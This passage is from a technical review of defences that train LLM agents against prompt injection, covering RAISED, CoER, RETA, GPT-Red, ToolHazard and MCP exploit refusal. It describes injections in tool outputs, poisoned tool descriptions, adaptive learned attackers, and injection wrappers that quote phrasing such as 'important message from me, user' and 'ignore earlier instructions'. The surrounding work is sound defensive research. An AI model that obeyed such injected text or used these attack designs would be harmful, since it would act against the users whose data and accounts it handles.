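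In the last step, a trainable copy, the student, learns from the frozen copy, the teacher. At each position i in the model's own part of a run, the researchers record q_i, the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens after reading the clean history h_i. The student reads either that history or the attacked version h̃_i, with half of the examples attacked. For one run, the loss is

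$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big),$$

where p_θ is the student's distribution and h'_i is whichever history the student read. Training minimises the average of this loss over all runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

where v runs over the possible tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and grows when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favoured. (To save storage, the researchers keep the teacher's 256 likeliest tokens at each position and lump the rest together.)

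In the weather example, the teacher reads a clean forecast and is about to report the temperature. The student reads the same forecast with an added order to mail advertisements, and has to give the same next-word probabilities as the teacher. When the student reads clean text, the loss keeps it close to the original model.

SecAlign's loss has no such anchor. It widens the gap in likelihood between a good answer and a bad one, and the gap can widen even while both become less likely. Dhouib and colleagues measured how far training moved the model from the original on 500 harmless questions. After equal training, the divergence was 0.029 with preference optimisation, 0.044 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.001 with their objective.

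Three models were tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks are longer, and the outside text in them sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. All attacks were in tool outputs.

| Model and benchmark | ASR: none | ASR: Meta-SecAlign | ASR: RAISED | Utility: none | Utility: Meta-SecAlign | Utility: RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
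| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 48.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 5.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen, AgentDyn | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 68.3% |

The results in the Meta-SecAlign column depend on when training stopped. Training Nemotron for twice as many steps cut its attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.7%, close to the RAISED figure, but its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

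### Every version resisted these attacks

RAISED changes both the training data and the objective, so Dhouib and colleagues varied them separately on Gemma. They made the comparison data by inserting instructions from unrelated conversations into the tool outputs in Glaive, a public collection of tool-use conversations.

| Data and objective | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn ASR | AgentDyn utility |
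|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive, supervised fine-tuning | 0.5% | 73.2% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| Glaive, preference optimisation | 1.8% | 79.1% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Glaive, RAISED objective | 1.1% | 80.1% | 2.1% | 55.5% |
| Own scenarios, preference optimisation | 1.0% | 82.2% | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| Own scenarios, RAISED objective | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

Utility varies widely, but the attack success rate (ASR) barely changes. The careful scenarios and the invariance objective kept the agent useful, but they don't explain its resistance to attacks, because training on random instructions pasted into someone else's data made it nearly as resistant.

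Crude, irrelevant injections were enough to protect the model from different attacks on different tasks, which could mean that training taught it a general rule that doesn't depend on the details of an attack. It seems more likely that these benchmarks are too easy to tell a good rule from a bad one, because Gong and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign models, also trained on unrelated instructions, were weak against on-topic ones. Supervised fine-tuning on Glaive also produced an agent that failed more than four-fifths of its AgentDyn tasks, yet it resisted the attacks as well as any of the others.

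### How far the test attacks differed from training

Meta-SecAlign offers the clearest evidence of transfer. The model was trained on attacks in single passages of text, then tested on AgentDojo, where the attacks appear in the tool outputs of agents working through several steps and have goals that the training never mentioned. But AgentDojo's attacks, like the yoga question, have a goal separate from the user's task. A model can resist both the training and test attacks by noticing that an instruction has nothing to do with what the user wanted.

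The held-out sets for IH-Challenge are new in a weaker sense, because Guo and colleagues changed who wrote the attacks but don't report keeping any method out of training. They instructed their training attacker to explore many strategies, and posing as a system message is an obvious one to try. The impersonation result may therefore come from testing the model on a method it had already seen in training, used by a different attacker. *ToolHazard* comes closer to testing new kinds of attack, because its training omits whole strategies.

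For RAISED, it is hard to judge how much the test attacks differed from the training attacks. The model generated its training attacks in several styles, with goals that fitted the scenario, while the benchmark attacks came from other researchers. All of these attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to the defended model, and Dhouib and colleagues limit their claims to such attacks.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that in later, broader testing by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a human-written collection targeting tool-using agents, once the researchers had corrected one grading error. But OpenAI trained the model on attacks from a powerful automated attacker, so its success can't be credited to simple hierarchy tasks alone.

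### What these methods trust

All three methods treat tool definitions as trusted, as the original hierarchy did, and this assumption matters more for tool poisoning than any of their scores. Chen and colleagues count the system prompt, including its list of tools, as a source of trusted instructions, and say that their method can't help when the agent has to work out for itself which part of its input to follow. Dhouib and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only tool outputs.

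RAISED's objective can train the student to obey a poisoned tool description, because the clean text c and the attacked text c̃ contain the same tool menu. If the weather tool's description includes a rule about adding advertisements to the user's mail, that rule is in both texts. A teacher that obeys it will write mail with the advertisement, and the loss will train the student to do the same. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that the student inherits the original model's errors on clean text, and obeying a poisoned description would be one of those errors.

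A developer could use the same loss to train against tool poisoning by giving the teacher the honest description and the student the poisoned one. Dhouib and colleagues did not try this, so whether the training would carry over to new kinds of poisoning is unknown.

Moving the trust boundary would be harder for Meta-SecAlign. If the agent's software put tool descriptions in the untrusted slot, a model that followed its training would ignore the weather server's instructions about mail, but it might also ignore the instructions for writing city names. Ranking messages by authority has the same limitation, since everything in a message gets the same level of authority.

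The scenarios in RAISED come closest to this problem. Useful guidance and injections both arrive in tool outputs, sometimes in similar wording, so the model can't separate them by source or style alone and has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request. That judgement would help with the order to mail every contact after a forecast, but less with the shadowing rule, which takes effect while the agent is sending a message the user asked for.

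## The case that the training attacker must adapt

Once a model resists every attack in a fixed set, further training on that set does little to improve its resistance, but a real attacker can keep looking for an attack that works. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, while template attacks failed outright.

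Several groups of researchers conclude that the attacker has to learn alongside the defender, partly because of how reinforcement learning works. Many methods run several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that scored above average. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSim2Real* that a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores the same. An attack that never succeeds is therefore nearly useless for training. A learning attacker would drop it and look for one that sometimes works. Once the agent in the weather example ignores every order in capitals, the attacker gets no reward for writing more of them and has to try something else, such as a polite note or a fake error message.

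An attacking model can revise its texts, as the one in IH-Challenge does. Training can also update the model's weights so that it becomes better at writing attacks. CoER (September 2026) combines the two methods.

### How CoER trains the attacker and the agent

*CoER* treats each task as a game between an agent and an attacker who controls text at certain places in the tool outputs. The agent may reach several of these places during one task. At each one, the attacker sees the user's request, the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, and writes a new injection. In the paper's illustration, a shopping agent ignores the first injection but falls for a revised one, leaking a one-time passcode while it completes the purchase.

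The attacker and the agent both start as copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. To teach the attacker a wide range of attacks, the researchers first had two stronger models attack the untrained agent. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the 3,995 conversations in which those attacks succeeded.

Next comes joint reinforcement learning. At the end of each run, one program checks whether the attack succeeded (a = 1 if it did, 0 if not) and another checks whether the agent completed the user's task (u = 1 or 0). The defender's reward is

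$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = 0 \text{ and } u = 1, \\ -0.2 & \text{if } a = 0 \text{ and } u = 0, \\ -1 & \text{if } a = 1. \end{cases}$$

The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failure in which all its attempts were properly formatted. Completing the purchase can't make up for leaking the passcode, because any successful attack costs the agent a full point. If S is the share of runs that the agent completes safely and A is the attack success rate, the average reward is

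$$\mathbb{E}[R_D] = 1.2\,S - 0.8\,A - 0.2.$$

An agent that refuses everything therefore averages a reward of −0.2. The untrained agent's results under adaptive attack work out to an average of about −0.06, so learning to refuse everything would have lowered its reward.

The agent and the attacker also train against older versions of each other. In 40% of the attacked training runs, the current agent faces the current attacker. In 25%, it faces an older attacker, which should keep the agent from forgetting how to resist earlier tricks. In another 25%, the current attacker faces an older agent. The remaining 10% use fixed templates.

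In the final stage, two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, served as teachers. They worked through the training tasks while facing attackers saved from the joint training. The researchers kept only runs in which the teacher completed the task and the attack failed. They fine-tuned the agent on 5,760 of these runs, including 853 in which the teacher never reached an injection.

### Fixed templates against a learning attacker

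For comparison, the researchers trained two versions of the same model on fixed templates alone. One used PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in CoER, and the other used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. They then tested every version on four fixed templates and on adaptive attacks in tool outputs. The adaptive attacks came from an attacker from CoER's joint training. Its weights were frozen, but it still revised its injections during each run.

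| Training | ASR, fixed templates | ASR, adaptive attacks | Safe completion, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed templates, PPO | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Fixed templates, GRPO | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| Joint training, current opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training, current and past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Full CoER | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

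Training on fixed templates with PPO cut the success rate of template attacks by more than half, but that of adaptive attacks by only a quarter. With GRPO, it barely helped against adaptive attacks. We would expect these results if a model trained on a fixed set of attacks mainly learns to resist that set.

However, joint training did only moderately better than PPO on fixed templates, with an adaptive ASR of 25.8% compared with 31.0%. Even that comparison is biased towards joint training, because its agent had practised against earlier and later versions of the test attacker. The demonstrations accounted for almost all of the remaining fall, from 25.8% to 0.2%.

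### What the demonstrations contribute

*CoER* uses a two-by-two experiment to separate the effect of the starting model from that of the demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned either the untrained model or the jointly trained one, using demonstrations that the teachers produced under either fixed attacks or attacks from the saved attackers. The teachers, the number of demonstrations and the amount of training were the same in all four cases. The table gives adaptive ASR from a single evaluation run, whereas the figures above are averages of three runs.

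| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained | 9.0% | 0.3% |

The 15.0% result counts somewhat against the view that the attacker must adapt. That model had not been trained against a learning attacker, yet it resisted adaptive attacks better than the jointly trained agent did before its demonstrations. Training a model to copy a strong agent under fixed attacks worked better than reinforcement learning against an attacker that kept improving.

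The other results in the table are more favourable. Changing only the attacks in the demonstrations cut ASR from 15.0% to 6.0% for the untrained model and from 9.0% to 0.3% for the jointly trained one. This compares fixed and learned attacks more cleanly than the PPO comparison does, although here too the test attacker came from the same training run as the attackers used for the demonstrations.

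Much of the final resistance may come from the teacher models. GLM-5.2 supplied 4,662 of the 5,760 demonstrations, and the same test attacker succeeded against it 0.4% of the time. CoER brought a 9-billion-parameter model to about its main teacher's level on this test. A developer whose model is already the strongest available would have no such teacher.

### Attackers from outside the training run

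The researchers also tested CoER on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks on agents. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could rewrite each failed attack once. The benchmark shares some tools and tasks with CoER's training, but its kinds of attack goal were new. Over 949 combinations of user task and attack goal, ASR was 37.4% for the untrained model, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% for full CoER.

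The demonstrations removed nearly all of the in-house attacker's successes but made little difference against GPT-5.4. Much of what the agent learned from them was probably specific to the attackers that helped produce them. They did make the agent more useful, raising safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%. Joint training, which looked weak on the in-house test, more than halved ASR against GPT-5.4. This gives the adaptive view some support, but *CoER* gives no AgentLAB result for the agents trained on fixed templates, so the gain may not depend on a learning attacker.

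The researchers also froze the finished agent and kept training their own attacker against it, but the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6%. The comparison with AgentLAB is rough because the tasks and goals differ, but one attacker can evidently stop finding new attacks that work while a different model still succeeds about one time in seven. The CoER attacker and agent share a base model, and the researchers acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might expose weaknesses that theirs misses.

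Hashmi and colleagues found a similar limit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent together with its attacker on simulated web pages, then tested the agent against attacks from Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that had played no part in training. The agent's task completion under these attacks rose from 23.0% before training to 30.7% after. But its completion without any attack also rose, from 74.9% to 81.3%, so the attacks lowered completion by about 52 percentage points before training and 51 after. Most of the improvement against Kimi-K3 therefore seems to come from greater competence at web tasks. The researchers measured only task completion, not how often the attacks made the agent carry out the attacker's goal.

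### Attackers that repeat themselves

A learning attacker can also make the training data narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment that used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, then added its successful attacks to a defender's training set. The attacker had converged on two templates, and its reward did not encourage it to look for other kinds of attack once it had one that worked. The defender improved against attacks like those in training, but the success rate of one held-out attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

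Their method, RETA, adds a reward for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and a judge scores from 1 to 5 how well a growing dictionary of earlier strategies explains it. If the score is e, the attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{e - 1}{4},$$

so a fully familiar strategy earns nothing and a completely new one earns 1.

Unlike CoER's attacker, this one trains against a frozen, undefended model, so it never adapts to the defender's progress. The defender then trains on the recorded attacks that worked. It earns reward for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and reasoning about whether each planned tool call follows from the user's request.

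He et al. trained on three groups of tasks from AgentDyn, tested on AgentDojo, and placed all attacks in tool outputs. They gave the attacker six attack families to start from and held out five others. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, including a test with genetic search, an adaptive attack that repeatedly modifies its most promising texts.

| Training | ASR, held-out families | ASR, genetic search |
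|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Learned attacks only | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Training on learned attacks carried over well, but training on fixed attacks did so poorly. (The paper reports the same attack success rate and utility on held-out families for another training variant, so the 4.2% figure may be a copying error.) The fixed attacks were weak, succeeding against the undefended model only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with 25% to 46% for the held-out families. Training on them may therefore have failed because they were too easy to resist, rather than because they never changed.

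The results for Meta-SecAlign support that explanation. Its training attacks are fixed too, but its ASR on the held-out families was 3.5%, close to RETA's 2.9%. The gap was larger only under adaptive attack, where ASR averaged 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 2.9% for RETA across six methods, though each method was tried on just 40 cases. A good fixed set of training attacks can evidently protect a model against other fixed families. Training on learned attacks seems to matter more when the attacker can search for a weakness in the defended model.

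### ARLAS and GPT-Red

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, an earlier and smaller experiment in joint training. The attacker inserts text into web pages to make an agent leak the user's personal details. The agent trains against every earlier version of the attacker, because an agent trained only against the latest version may forget how to resist an old trick while learning to resist a new one. The attacker can then return to the old trick.

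On web tasks held out from training, the strongest attacker succeeded 55% of the time against an untrained Gemma 3 12B agent, 39% against an agent trained with a frozen attacker that revised its texts by evolutionary search, and 34% against the ARLAS agent. On AgentDojo, which the researchers had not used in training, ASR was 6.3% for the untrained agent, 6.5% for the agent trained with the frozen attacker, and 5.4% for the ARLAS agent. These results favour training with an attacker that learns, but on AgentDojo's new tasks and attacks, ARLAS improved on the untrained agent by less than one percentage point.

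OpenAI's project was far larger. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. It also trains against many different defenders, because attackers in early runs with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of tricks, much as RETA's pilot attacker did.

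One of OpenAI's smaller experiments separates the effect of an attacker revising its attacks from the effect of it learning, which CoER's comparisons do not. OpenAI trained defenders on IH-Challenge tasks against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its drafts, and a model that was itself learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out evaluations and ended up the most robust. The attacks were in chat messages, so the experiment doesn't establish that training against a learning attacker has the same advantage for attacks in tool text.

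OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded.

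These tests are demanding, but OpenAI selected the held-out material by strength, dataset and domain, so a method in the test half could also appear in the training half. One such method is text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which GPT-Red discovered during its training. In chat-based tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Adaptive training can clearly fix a weakness that the attacker finds, but this result doesn't measure resistance to attacks that the attacker misses. OpenAI also reports no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained only on fixed attacks, so how much of its resistance comes from GPT-Red is unknown.

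### Attackers that write tool definitions

None of these four projects attacked tool definitions, so their results do not directly measure resistance to tool poisoning. CoER's attacker writes only in tool outputs and never sees the tools' full parameter lists. GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and its designers consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control the tool itself. ARLAS placed its attacks in web pages, and RETA placed them in tool outputs.

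The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does write tool definitions, along with the rest of the task, including the user's request and the tool outputs. Its training covers six categories of attack, including injection through tool descriptions. A judge model gives the agent +1 or −1 for safety and another +1 or −1 for doing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average score.

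The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on MCP Security Bench, whose attacks target tool names and descriptions, parameters and responses. The attack success rate (ASR) was 60.4% for the untrained model and 38.6% after training with a frozen attacker. It fell to 32.9% when the attacker learned too, and to 31.3% when the researchers also gave more weight to tasks on which the agent's results varied. Training with the frozen attacker therefore achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement. ASR on AgentDojo's tool-output attacks fell from 22.2% to 6.7% with the frozen attacker and to 6.2% with the full method.

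The frozen attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* kept generating new attacks during training, so the experiment does not compare a learning attacker with a fixed set of texts. The 31.3% figure also combines several channels, and the training included tool-description attacks. The result is evidence that this kind of training helps when tool definitions are among the targets, but it doesn't measure transfer to a held-out family of tool poisoning.

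Attackers who poison tool descriptions also have to adapt differently from CoER's attacker, which knows the user's task and can revise its injection partway through the task. The owner of the weather server writes the description before any user makes a request. The owner could still adapt between users by changing the description and watching which version gets more advertisements sent.

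## How much of a held-out gain comes from the attack training

An agent can become more resistant during training without learning anything from the attacks. The training also gives it practice at using tools, and an agent that is better at its tasks may be harder to distract. Hashmi and colleagues' web agent, for example, improved almost as much on pages without attacks as on pages with them. To find out whether resistance carries over to a new attack family, researchers have to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the practice.

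### The four models in a held-out test

A leave-one-family-out test can separate them. Suppose the held-out family is instructions in Finnish. Researchers measure ASR on Finnish attacks for four versions of the same model:

- an untrained version
- a "clean" version, trained on ordinary tasks that contain no attacks
- an "others" version, trained on the same tasks with every attack family except Finnish
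- an "all" version, trained on the same tasks with every family, including Finnish

If a is a version's ASR on Finnish attacks, the contribution of attack training is

$$C = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{others}},$$

and the remaining gap is

$$G = a_{\text{others}} - a_{\text{all}}.$$

C measures how much training on the other attacks lowered ASR on Finnish ones, beyond the reduction from practice. G measures how much further ASR falls when the training includes Finnish attacks too. C should be large and G near zero if the model has learned a general rule, and the reverse if it has only learned to recognise its training attacks.

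A study that compares only the untrained and others versions can't tell these cases apart, because

$$a_{\text{untrained}} - a_{\text{others}} = (a_{\text{untrained}} - a_{\text{clean}}) + C.$$

The part in brackets is the effect of practice, which can be larger than C. It can also be negative, because a more capable agent may be better at carrying out an attacker's orders.

The versions also have to match in the amount of training. If the clean version trains on fewer tasks than the others version, C partly reflects extra practice on tasks. If the all version trains on more attacks in total, G partly reflects that extra training. One attack family may be unusually easy, so researchers should hold out each family in turn. Even then, a large C shows only that something from the attack training carried over, and it may not be source discipline.

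### ToolHazard's version of the test

*ToolHazard* (August 2026) reports results for all four versions. Its researchers had language models build simulated workplaces with working tools, such as a hospital's patient records. An attacking model looks for a free-text field that the agent will read during its task, such as a patient's medical history, and adds an instruction there, so the attacks arrive in tool outputs. Small programs then check the final state of the simulation to measure how much of the user's task and how much of the attacker's task the agent carried out.

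The researchers used six wrappers and trained Qwen3-8B on three of them. In the first, the attacker says that the task is complete and tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The second disguises the attacker's order as an important message from the user, and the third presents it as a rule the model has not yet satisfied. The three held-out wrappers were a fake conversation, a supposed change in how the task will be graded, and a suggested tool call with the arguments already filled in.

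The model first learned from successful runs without attacks. It then went through reinforcement learning in attacked environments, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}},$$

where the two terms measure completion of the user's task and of the attacker's. An agent that does nothing earns zero. The clean version had both kinds of training, but without attacks. The results below are for the three held-out wrappers, and utility is the completion of the user's tasks under attack.

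| Training of Qwen3-8B | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.19% | 65.57% |
| Clean tasks | 28.75% | 71.98% |
| The three other wrappers | 26.92% | 73.31% |
| All six wrappers | 25.45% | 74.59% |

Training on the three other wrappers cut ASR by 10.27 points compared with no training. Clean training alone accounts for 8.44 of those points, or 82%. The contribution of attack training is only

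$$C = 28.75 - 26.92 = 1.83 \text{ points},$$

and the remaining gap is

$$G = 26.92 - 25.45 = 1.47 \text{ points}.$$

The researchers take the small gap as a sign that resistance transferred to unseen attacks, and there is some evidence for this. Training on all six wrappers improved on clean training by 3.30 points, and training on the three other wrappers improved on it by 1.83 points. By that measure, 55% of the benefit carried over.

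But there was very little benefit to carry over. Even the model trained on the test wrappers carried out about a quarter of what the attackers wanted. A small G is weak evidence of a general rule when training on a family barely helps against that same family.

It is unclear why clean training helped so much. The model may have become better at finishing long tasks, which would make it harder to divert; the test tasks take about 16 steps on average. Without the clean version for comparison, all 10.27 points would have seemed to come from the attack training.

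### Whether 1.83 points is more than noise

The test had at most 261 cases, since there were 87 tasks and three held-out wrappers. For two ASRs p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent cases, the standard error of the difference is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

(This is the formula for attacks that either succeed or fail. *ToolHazard* also gives partial credit, which can only make the scores less variable.) For the clean and others versions, the formula gives

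$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2875 \times 0.7125 + 0.2692 \times 0.7308}{261}} \approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 points. A 95% interval for C therefore runs from about −6 to +10 points. The data are compatible with attack training that did nothing, and also with attack training that did as much as the practice. The 55% figure is even less certain, because it divides one noisy difference by another.

The true standard error may be smaller, because both versions faced the same cases and a case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 points, which is still as large as C. On the other hand, each task appears three times with different wrappers, so the 261 cases aren't fully independent. A second training run might also give a slightly different model. With independent cases, researchers would need about 4,600 per version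 to distinguish a difference of 1.83 points from zero at the usual 95% level.

The 8.44 points from clean training are on firmer ground, at about two standard errors, but that isn't overwhelming either.

*ToolHazard* also reports two different baselines for the untrained Qwen3-8B without explaining the discrepancy. In the main results, the model's ASR on these three wrappers is 48%, 53% and 54%, an average of 52%. In the held-out experiment, it is 37.19%. The difference of about 15 points is larger than the effect of the training, so a change in the test conditions could affect ASR more than the training did.

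### Held-out wrappers with familiar wording

The three held-out wrappers are also less new than their names suggest. The paper prints all six wrappers, and the held-out one with the suggested tool call has the same text as one of the training wrappers up to the attacker's order, beginning with "This is an important message from me, user, to you, model". Both end by telling the model that it can then return to its original task. The held-out wrapper adds the tool call in between.

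The fake conversation reuses parts of the same training wrapper, including the demand that the model do something else before the user's task. The change in grading has its own wording, but like another training wrapper, it presents the attacker's order as a requirement the model still has to meet.

A model that had learned to distrust "important messages" could therefore resist much of the held-out test by relying on that cue. This should have made C larger, which makes 1.83 points look even less impressive. *ToolHazard* reports only the average for the three wrappers. Separate results would have helped, because the change in grading is the best test of the three.

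A simple text search would have caught the overlap. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) describes such a search for detectors, small classifiers that screen tool outputs before an agent reads them. After normalizing spacing and capitalization, Liu searched a detector's training data for the first 80 characters of each test attack and the first 120 characters of each harmless test document. This method finds only exact matches, so it gives a minimum for the overlap. It would still flag *ToolHazard*'s suggested tool call, whose first 80 characters match those of the training wrapper.

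Liu's results also show that an attack can be new in more than one way. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. In both tests, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts caused a false alarm.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from InjecAgent, but only as short, separate prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the tool outputs of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so having seen the exact words gave it no advantage once the surrounding text had changed. Detectors are much simpler than agents, so the same may not hold for a fine-tuned language model. But a held-out wrapper tests only one kind of novelty if everything around it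 stays the same. *ToolHazard* has this limitation because one pipeline built both its training and test environments. The researchers kept the two sets separate, although a product review system for an online shop is listed in both.

### A larger contribution on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a better test of new surroundings because other researchers built its tasks and tools. Its attacks are also in tool outputs. On AgentDojo, *ToolHazard* compares the clean versions of two models with versions trained on all six wrappers.

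| Training | ASR, 4B model | Utility, 4B model | ASR, 8B model | Utility, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.23% | 30.03% | 29.16% | 43.05% |
| Clean tasks | 13.07% | 40.14% | 27.08% | 46.53% |
| All six wrappers | 7.17% | 41.73% | 18.34% | 52.08% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, clean training lowered ASR by 2.08 points, and adding attacks to the training lowered it by another 8.74. The held-out result was nearly the opposite, with most of the reduction coming from clean training.

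However, the 8.74 points may not be a fair comparison, because the researchers may have tested the attack-trained version on all of AgentDojo and the other versions on only part of it. The 8-billion-parameter model's percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 144, except the attack-trained version's 18.34%, which corresponds to 174 out of 949. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), a paper about a different defence, reports that AgentDojo now has 949 cases.

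The 4-billion-parameter model doesn't have this problem, because all of its percentages are consistent with a total of 949 cases. Its ASR was 5.90 points lower after attack training than after clean training, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the attacks that carried over to unfamiliar tasks and tools.

*ToolHazard*'s AgentDojo result is weak evidence of resistance to a new attack family. The paper doesn't name the AgentDojo attack it used, but the versions trained on all six wrappers had already seen attacks similar to each of the usual candidates. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes six of these attack families. One poses as an important message from the user, one names a tool and supplies its arguments, and several tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

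Familiar wrappers can't fully explain the larger contribution, though. On *ToolHazard*'s own benchmark, where all six wrappers appear in both training and testing, attack training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ASR by just 1.21 points beyond clean training, from 19.27% to 18.06%.

Experiments with RETA by He and colleagues also suggest a larger contribution from attack training, here on held-out families. Training on learned attacks lowered ASR on those families by over 20 points more than training on fixed attacks. If the two versions had equal practice at the tasks, and the fixed attacks did no harm, that difference must come from the attacks. *ToolHazard*'s small C may therefore reflect its particular training more than attack training in general.

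### Fine-tuning on MCP exploits

The training attacks so far came mainly from prompt-injection research. In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) instead trained models to refuse requests that exploit real security flaws through MCP tools. The flaws came from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which then had 291,161 entries. About 34,000 of these concerned suitable kinds of attack, such as credential theft and remote access. GPT-4o judged that an agent could carry out 1,150 of them with the ten tools of a standard MCP file server, which can read, write, move and search for files.

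For each of the 1,150, GPT-4o wrote a friendly request that would lead to the attack. One asks to "peek" into system logs, which might contain useful hints about credentials. Halloran calls these requests falsely benign because they lack the words that usually signal an attack. In earlier work, Halloran and Brandon Radosevich found that Llama 3 models refused certain attacks containing words such as "hack" or "steal" but complied once those words were removed. The models were clearly relying on a surface cue, which they had learned in their ordinary safety training.

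Halloran trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind SecAlign's loss. For an attack, the preferred answer is a refusal and the dispreferred one is the series of tool calls that would carry it out. For a harmless request, the preferred answer uses the right tool and the dispreferred one uses its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it. The training set had 1,035 attacks and 1,035 harmless requests. The other 115 attacks were kept for testing.

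Each model answered every test attack ten times, and Halloran counted an attack as strictly refused only if the model refused all ten times. This standard is demanding, since a model that refuses 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would strictly refuse only 35% of attacks. It is still useful because an attacker who can keep asking needs only one success. The best of the eight models strictly refused 23.8% of the attacks before training, and the best after training refused 34%. The paper's reported average of 6.7% after training can't be right, because two of the models strictly refused 34% and 23.9%, which would put the average above 7% even if the other six strictly refused none.

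*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a follow-up by Halloran (2026), reports average refusal rates over the ten attempts, which are naturally higher. It adds SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses labels marking answers as safe or unsafe. The last column is for a method without training, which finds the training examples most similar to the request, both harmless ones and attacks, and puts them in the prompt as behaviour to follow or avoid.

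| Model | Untrained | DPO | SafeDPO | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 64% |

Fine-tuning never raised the refusal rate above 47%, and it hardly affected the two DeepSeek models. Halloran tried ten forms of the DPO loss on the smallest Llama model, and none did better than the standard one. Training the largest model for 90 passes through the data instead of 15 didn't help much either. One possible reason is that the training adjusted small added matrices instead of all the model's weights and used a very low learning rate.

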